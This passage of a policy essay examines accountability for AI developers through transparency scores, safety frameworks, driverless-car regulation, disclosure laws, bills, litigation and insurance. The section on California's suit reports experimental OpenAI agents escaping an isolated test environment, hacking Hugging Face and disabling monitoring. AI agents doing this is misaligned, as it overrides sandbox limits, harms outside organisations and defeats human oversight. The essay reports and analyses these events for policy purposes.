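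Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, largely because companies gave the researchers previously unpublished information. In 2025 it fell to 40, partly because the researchers had made the index harder, but they also concluded that companies had become less open.

There is decent evidence that scores can lead companies to disclose more, at least for a while, but very little that they change which models companies release. Anthropic had the top grade in the Safety Index when it dropped its promise to pause. Los Angeles restaurants had to display their grades at the door, but people choosing a chatbot rarely see a safety score, so a company with a low score probably loses few customers.

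### How far the weapons comparison holds

The Nunn-McCurdy Act is the closest parallel among the overrun cases, because it also sets a threshold, a default consequence and a way to continue.

| | Nunn-McCurdy Act | Anthropic, since version 3.0 | OpenAI, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Growth in cost per unit | Company's judgement of a model's abilities | Company's judgement of a model's abilities |
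| Default | Terminate the program | Keep set safeguards and explain the risk | Add safeguards, and halt development at Critical until they are specified |
| Who can let it continue | Secretary of defense | Anthropic, with approval from its board and trust if the case relies on rivals' risks | OpenAI's leadership |
| Test | Five conditions set by Congress | A written argument about risk | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
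| Who can change the rule | Congress | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays for a mistake | Taxpayers | Mostly users and outsiders | Mostly users and outsiders |

In each case, the organisation that wants to continue decides whether it may, using a test loose enough to pass. The Pentagon terminated about one in eight programs that had a critical breach. Neither Anthropic's level 3 decision nor OpenAI's Critical rating led to a cancelled model, but two cases are too few to establish a rate.

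The largest difference is who can change the rule. Congress stopped the Pentagon from revising its cost baselines to avoid breaches. Anthropic's policy went through eight versions in 32 months, and nobody outside the company can require it to measure a new model against an old threshold. The company could voluntarily state in each risk report whether its models would have triggered the earlier versions. This would take little work and would let readers judge whether a revision made the rule more accurate or just more convenient.

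A weapon's cost is also much easier to measure than a model's abilities. Auditors can calculate a 37% rise in unit cost even if they disagree about its causes. Anthropic had real difficulty with its biology tests, and a numerical threshold would have produced false precision. An AI company that delays a release by a month may also lose business to a rival that doesn't wait, a pressure the Air Force doesn't face when it delays Sentinel. The company bears the full loss from a delay immediately, while much of the harm from releasing too early falls on other people.

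The comparison is least useful on reversibility. A government can't recover what it has spent on a half-built weapon, but OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o within days and with little loss. A developer can also patch a model, tighten its classifiers or suspend a group of users without affecting the others. A company can therefore reasonably accept more uncertainty about ordinary misbehaviour before release than an aircraft regulator would, provided that it monitors the model and will act on what it finds.

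But OpenAI's framework covers only dangers whose harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", so by the company's own definition, withdrawing a model later would not undo the harm. Some releases can't be reversed either. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model's files, other people have copies. An attacker who has used a model to find a flaw still knows about the flaw after the developer closes the account.

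## What regulators, courts and insurers do with AI safety records

Operators of driverless taxis in California need a permit, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend or restrict. They must report their collisions, so the DMV has a record to act on. It used its power over permits against two leading companies, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude need no such permit in the United States. State laws require their developers to publish and report certain information, and courts and insurers deal with any harm afterwards.

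### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV said that Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the stop, and that the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

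Cruise disputed this. Lawyers it hired found that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise later admitted sending federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise had claimed earlier in 2023 that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. The claim meant little once the DMV doubted that the company was telling it everything. The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine.

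Waymo, a sister company of Google, has a much longer record. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver. That is close to the 275 million miles that would be enough, if there had been no deaths, to draw a conclusion about the death rate. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, Waymo had about 185 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 1,026 over the same distance, or 0.7 against 3.8 per million miles.

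Waymo produced that comparison itself, but an outside study reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, studied roughly 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026) is more sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, partly because data on driverless cars are harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

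California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of them had entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A video of this spread widely. The ban covers Waymo's permits for both driverless service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

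Waymo had 271 million miles of data when California's DMV banned it from freeways. One video may have hurried the decision, but the DMV's stated reason was a pattern of incidents. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the agency as citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo had paused freeway rides for the same problem in May. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions, then resumed the rides later in the year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

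The crash statistics could not have answered the DMV's question. Waymo says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing, so the incident adds nothing to a count of injury crashes. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so freeways probably account for a small share of the 271 million miles. An average over all roads is weak evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway lane at night. The DMV treated harmless failures as a warning, which NASA had not done with the shuttle's eroded seals.

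Under the ban, Waymo's cars can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune (2026). The company can also keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before the DMV lifts the ban, and the DMV has set no date. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

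A driverless car's recall is usually a software update, so Waymo can often correct its whole fleet without taking it off the road. It did this in December 2025, after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. By 30 November 2026 it had issued two more recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Freeway incursions continued after one recall, so a regulator still needs to check whether the fix worked.

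### What the disclosure laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both apply mainly to companies with revenue above $500m that train the largest models. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

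| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Public safety framework, and a public report on each new model | Public safety framework | Framework and model report, sent to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
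| Power to stop a release | None | None | European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, which makes its voluntary promises partly enforceable. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

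SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that a break-in that hurt nobody falls outside all of them. The reports go to the state's emergency office and are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't use them to calculate a base rate.

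New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have barred a company from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban before she signed the bill.

The EU can act more forcefully, but only after a model is on the market. Signatories of the code promise to proceed only if they judge the serious risks acceptable, and they write the criteria themselves. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so it is too early to tell how willing it is to use them. Still, a company has a reason to take the report seriously if it knows an authority can withdraw its model.

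### Three bills in Congress

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three American proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on prior approval. A developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it, so the model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without them, a regulator might struggle to justify blocking a model whose developer had met every written requirement.

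The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do the most on evaluators and liability. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long delay given that AI systems change every few months.

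Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the most serious known incident of 2026, because the models involved were still experimental. Resident evaluators might have noticed the early signs if the company had shown them its internal tests.

All three bills would give the decision to someone outside the company, unlike the frameworks that developers write for themselves. But officials who can stop a programme may rarely do so, as the Pentagon's waivers for overbudget weapons show. Much would depend on whether the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business, would refuse a leading American company.

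### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

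The claim rests on what OpenAI knew beforehand. According to the complaint, the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could act destructively and deceptively to finish a task, but still removed safeguards while testing them. In the weeks before the attack, the state alleges, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

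OpenAI has also admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret because the opening of the complaint doesn't give the number of tests OpenAI ran or how many of these cases came before July. Cases that occurred later, or that OpenAI discovered later, can show that its safeguards were poor but not that it could have foreseen the attack. The alleged signs from the weeks before the attack are better evidence of that, if the state can prove that somebody at OpenAI saw them or should have.

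OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Those steps are relevant to what a court should order now, but OpenAI took them all after the attack.

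The argument that everybody has the same problem partly works against OpenAI, because if such incidents are common in the industry, they are easier to foresee. OpenAI could still use it to claim that it was no more careless than its rivals, but American courts have long refused to treat that as a complete defence. In 1932, for example, an appeals court held tug owners responsible for sailing without working radios, though most tugs had none.

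California is suing OpenAI under two laws much older than SB 53, on unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants the court to change OpenAI's practices and take away the profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But judges can count violations differently, and in 2020 a California judge fined Johnson & Johnson $344m, later reduced to $302m, by counting each of its misleading communications about a medical device as a separate violation.

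A lawsuit can also force a company to reveal evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order the company to produce more. Outsiders could then see internal records that the company would not choose to publish, though possibly years after the event.

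Outside California, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, and alleges that the company disregarded repeated warnings from experts. No court has yet ruled on whether a developer's own safety record made a harm foreseeable. If one ruled that it did, ignoring such records would become expensive for developers, even without a regulator.

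### How insurers price AI

Insurers have a stronger reason than most institutions to take base rates seriously, because they lose their own money when they ignore them, usually within a year or two. For example, after ransomware attacks drove American insurers' losses on standalone cyber policies to about 73% of premiums in 2020, they raised prices and began refusing customers who lacked basic protections such as two-factor authentication.

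Many insurers have started by limiting their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. An insurer doesn't need to estimate a risk it excludes, so an exclusion doesn't show that the insurer thinks the risk is high.

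Actuaries normally price a customer by combining its own history with the results of similar customers:

expected loss rate = *Z* × customer's own rate + (1 − *Z*) × rate for its class, where *Z* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of years of data on the customer. The constant *k* is large when one year's results are mostly chance and small when customers differ a lot. Smith and Winkler apply the same kind of correction to cost estimates. A new AI product has an *n* near zero, so the premium depends almost entirely on the class, and the insurer has to decide whether an AI agent belongs with software, human professionals or neither.

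A short record without claims doesn't help an insurer much in setting a price. Suppose an insurer has sold 200 one-year policies without a claim. The true claim rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5% a year. If each claim pays $10m, the expected loss per policy is $150,000 a year at that rate, but $10,000 if the true rate is 0.1%. The insurer has to charge for this uncertainty, so a careful customer may reasonably find the price too high.

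Insurers worry even more about many customers failing together. An insurer might sell 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1m claim. It should expect to pay $10m a year on average, whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, a one-in-100 bad year costs roughly $18m. If all the customers rely on one model that fails for all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1bn and otherwise pays nothing. Few insurers could survive a $1bn loss, even if they had estimated the average accurately.

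The new policies therefore tend to cover measurable failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when a chatbot's performance falls well below its tested level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, audits AI agents against its own standard before arranging cover. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Insurers could make good use of records like OpenAI's scored forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour for these policies, but the policies offer little help with catastrophes.

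Driverless cars again have better data. A 2024 study compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on whether the police recorded a crash, though Waymo wrote the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

Insurers can restrict the use of a product only if someone needs their cover. California requires driverless car companies to show that they can pay at least $5m in damages. Nobody requires the developers of the largest AI models to insure against severe harm, so a company that can't find cover can operate without it.

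### Objections to binding rules

Penalties can discourage companies from looking for problems. The suit against OpenAI cites the company's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that publishing such research is dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describes the same incentive and quotes legal advice warning companies about written records of hazards.

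They would make the documents compulsory, because a company that can choose will tend to leave out whatever reflects badly on it. Aviation has a complementary approach. Since 1976, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA have usually escaped the FAA's penalty for it. A similar rule for AI could protect developers that report incidents promptly and punish concealment, which was a large part of the case against Cruise. It should not excuse a developer from paying for damage to others.

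Companies can also learn to satisfy a measure without making anything safer, as surgeons did when they avoided the sickest patients. Models that can tell when they are being tested make this problem worse. Regulators can reduce it by checking reported results against outcomes and by reserving the right to act on evidence outside the official measure. The DMV acted on such evidence when it restricted Waymo over incidents that its injury statistics don't include.

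Delay can harm people too. If Waymo's figures are right, there are about three extra injury crashes for every million miles that people drive themselves instead of riding with Waymo. But the DMV can't use that rate to estimate the harm from its freeway ban, because human drivers crash less often per mile on freeways and nobody has published a separate comparison for Waymo there. The benefits of releasing a general-purpose model earlier are even harder to measure, and a rival may offer most of them anyway. The harm from waiting is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow and reviews fast.

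In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, and called for rules based on empirical evidence. Casper and his co-authors argue that such demands can be self-defeating, because companies control much of the evidence and easily measured harms get the most attention. They compare the demands to the tobacco industry's calls for more research in the 1960s. The comparison is a fair warning, but some people who ask for evidence have no product to protect, and a policy based on a mistaken forecast can also do harm.

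Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing the first kind, such as a ban on a type of model, but think it is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner, because registration, outside assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. Rules of the second kind are usually cheap, and large developers already follow some of them voluntarily. Newsom signed SB 53, which consists mostly of such rules, a year after his veto.

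Critics fear that disclosure rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is how policy should work. The history of railways and weapons suggests that legislators may instead receive the evidence and do nothing. A law could reduce that risk by stating in advance which reported results would trigger a review by someone outside the company with the power to suspend the model.
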